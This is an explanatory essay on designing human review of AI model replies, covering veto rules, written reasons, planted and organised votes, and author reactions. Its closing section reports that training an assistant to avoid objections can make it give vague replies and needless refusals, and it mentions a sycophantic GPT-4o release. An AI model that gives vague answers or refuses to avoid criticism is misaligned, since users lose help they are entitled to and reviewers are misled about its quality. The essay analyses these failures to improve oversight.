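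*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including doctors, elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants generally acted alone too often. Fear of sole responsibility for a bad outcome held them back somewhat when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. In human oversight, the same fear might make reviewers veto too often if they expect more blame for sending a bad reply than for blocking a good one.

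A reviewer who made this adjustment would rarely object, so the overseer would not learn her own opinion of the reply. Under a single veto, her objection changes the result only if her four colleagues approve, and in the shop a reply in that situation is bad only 2% of the time. One of the models that Bostrom and colleagues discuss has the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The shop could follow it by asking reviewers to object whenever they think a reply is bad, and using its threshold to decide which replies to block.

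Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that people acting alone have done a lot of good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A lone objector can also be right. The 2% figure assumes that all five reviewers are equally well informed, and it would be badly wrong if only the objector knew the returns policy.

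### Vetoes with reasons

A written reason can help an overseer tell an informed objection from a mistaken one. Apache, a foundation whose volunteers develop open-source software, normally requires three approvals and no objections before a programmer can change a project's code. Nobody can overrule a qualified voter's veto, but it counts only if she gives a technical justification, such as a security problem. Nobody can veto a release of finished software, which needs at least three approvals and more votes for than against. This may be because a blocked release can hold up everyone who uses the software, while a rejected code change means some rework for its author.

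In the five-reviewer example, about 268 of every 1,000 replies get exactly one objection, and only about six of those are bad. If the shop always acted on lone objections, it would block 262 good replies. If it always ignored them, it would send six bad ones. If each objector has to write a reason, such as "the limit is 30 days", a colleague can check it against the policy and avoid most errors of both kinds, but this takes 268 checks and makes customers wait. The effort of writing a reason may also discourage careless objections, as a bet does.

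However, a reviewer can be right without being able to explain why. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Under Apache's rule, a veto on that basis would have had no weight, but Apache also lets people express weaker objections with fractional votes. A vote of −0.5 can mean that someone dislikes an idea but can't justify the dislike rationally, while −0.9 means that they really dislike it but won't block it. These are advisory rejections, and several of them on the same output could be a reason to investigate.

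A reason can also help the overseer find an acceptable replacement. *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (Connor, 2026) studies a program that must choose a committee of $k$ people without knowing which candidates the voters approve of. Whenever the program proposes a committee that underrepresents a group of voters, it receives an objection. A short objection names only a missing candidate whom everyone in the group supports. A full objection also identifies the group and how many seats the group can claim.

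A weaker standard of fairness requires that, if the group is large enough to claim two seats, its members between them approve of at least two people on the committee. The extra detail makes no difference under this standard. The program can keep every candidate that an objection names, and it will find an acceptable committee after at most $k$ rejections.

The stronger standard requires at least one member of the group to personally approve of two people on the committee. The program can no longer keep every candidate it encounters, so it must select which ones to drop. With full objections, Connor's method needs at most 293 rejections for a committee of ten. With short objections, the proven limit is far larger if the program makes no random choices. Dropping a random member each time brings the average back to 293 or fewer. No one yet knows whether a better method without randomness could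 close the gap.

Connor's objections are always truthful, and even the short ones suggest a correction, which a thumbs-down does not.

### Planted votes and organised flagging

Reviewers who can see earlier votes may copy them. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this on a news website by adding one random upvote or downvote to some comments. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments. A planted upvote raised the average final rating by 25%. A planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who disagreed with it. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

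On the discussion site Reddit, by contrast, Glenski and Weninger (2016) found in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that one random downvote reduced the final score by an average of 5% for posts and 37% for comments. A few items with extremely high scores make these averages uncertain, but the reductions were still significant without the highest-scoring 1%.

Reddit's ranking may explain the difference. It puts items with higher scores first and by default shows only the top 200 comments on a post, so an early downvote can hide a comment from people who would have corrected the score. A binding veto goes further, because if the shop blocks a reply after one objection, nobody else gets a chance to disagree.

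One remedy is to hide earlier votes until a reviewer has cast her own. This helps keep reviewers' mistakes independent, which the five-reviewer calculation requires. Glenski and Weninger describe a study that compared two online platforms. Ratings followed regular patterns on the platform where users could not see earlier ratings, but tended to become either neutral or polarised on the one where they could. Other differences between the platforms may have contributed.

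Hiding votes does not stop people who have agreed in advance to object. Suppose ten of a shop's 100 reviewers work together to block replies that mention a rival product. If the shop assigns five reviewers at random to each reply, the chance that at least one belongs to the group is 42%, and the chance that at least three do is 0.7%. Majority rule with random assignment therefore protects the shop much better than letting a single objection block a reply, unless reviewers can choose which replies they judge.

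A public "report" button lets people choose which replies to target, so a small group could easily reach a fixed threshold of 20 reports. A popular reply could also reach it by accident. If 10,000 people read a good reply and one in 200 reports it by mistake, it gets 50 reports. Dividing reports by readers corrects for popularity but doesn't stop a small group from targeting a reply, so the overseer could ask randomly chosen reviewers to check the reply before blocking it.

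Some objectors are linked to one another, though they aren't necessarily organised. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) found in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* that people who downvoted the same comment on CNN's website were likely to have voted on one another's comments before. But different people voted on each author's successive comments, so there was little sign of groups following an author from one comment to the next.

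### How authors respond to rejection

Cheng and colleagues mainly studied how downvotes affect the people who receive them. They analysed about 42 million comments on four news sites and paired commenters who had written comments of similar quality, one of which was received well and the other badly. The commenters who got a bad reception wrote worse comments afterwards and downvoted other people more in the following week. Good receptions had no consistent effect on quality. Commenters also posted about 30% more often after a bad reception and 20% more often after a good one, but 15% less often if they got no votes.

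The researchers used a program to match comments by quality, but it estimated quality from the words alone and agreed only modestly with human judgements, so some of the paired comments may have differed in ways it missed. The results also concern human authors. When people oversee an AI assistant, retaliation is a danger mainly if employees edit its replies and then judge one another's edits. Keeping reviewers anonymous and assigning them at random would make it harder to punish a particular colleague.

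Explanations may soften the effect of a rejection, but not always. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million cases in which Reddit moderators removed content and left a comment for the user who posted it. More detailed explanations were associated with less later rule-breaking in routine cases, but could backfire after serious violations. Users also complied more, and were less likely to stop posting, when the message came from a bot rather than a human moderator or a moderators' shared account. These are correlations, and bots may handle simpler cases. Of the 480 interactions tested between wording and situation, only 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

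### Bland replies and needless refusals

Training an AI system to avoid objections can make it less useful. Suppose the shop's assistant can either state the returns limit or give a vague reply telling the customer to consult the website, and each reviewer objects to only 2% of the vague replies. If one objection blocks a reply, 90% of vague replies pass, but only 59% of correct, specific ones do. If blocking requires a majority, at least 99% of both pass. Rewarding the assistant for replies that pass would therefore push it towards vagueness much more strongly when one objection is enough to block.

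Needless refusals are most likely if the only people with a veto are checking for harm. Someone checking for dangerous advice has no reason to object when the assistant declines to explain how to descale a kettle. The customer does, so allowing objections to unhelpful replies would prevent some needless refusals, although customers also object to justified ones.

Rewarding accepted outputs also helps. If Cursor only penalised its model for rejected suggestions, the model would do best by suggesting nothing. Cursor rewards accepted suggestions too, so the model gains by showing ones that programmers are likely to accept.

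An overseer can check for blandness with a fixed set of ordinary questions the assistant should answer, much as Meta tested its chatbots for refusals of acceptable requests. If objections fall after training but the shop's assistant also answers fewer test questions correctly, it may just be giving reviewers less to object to.
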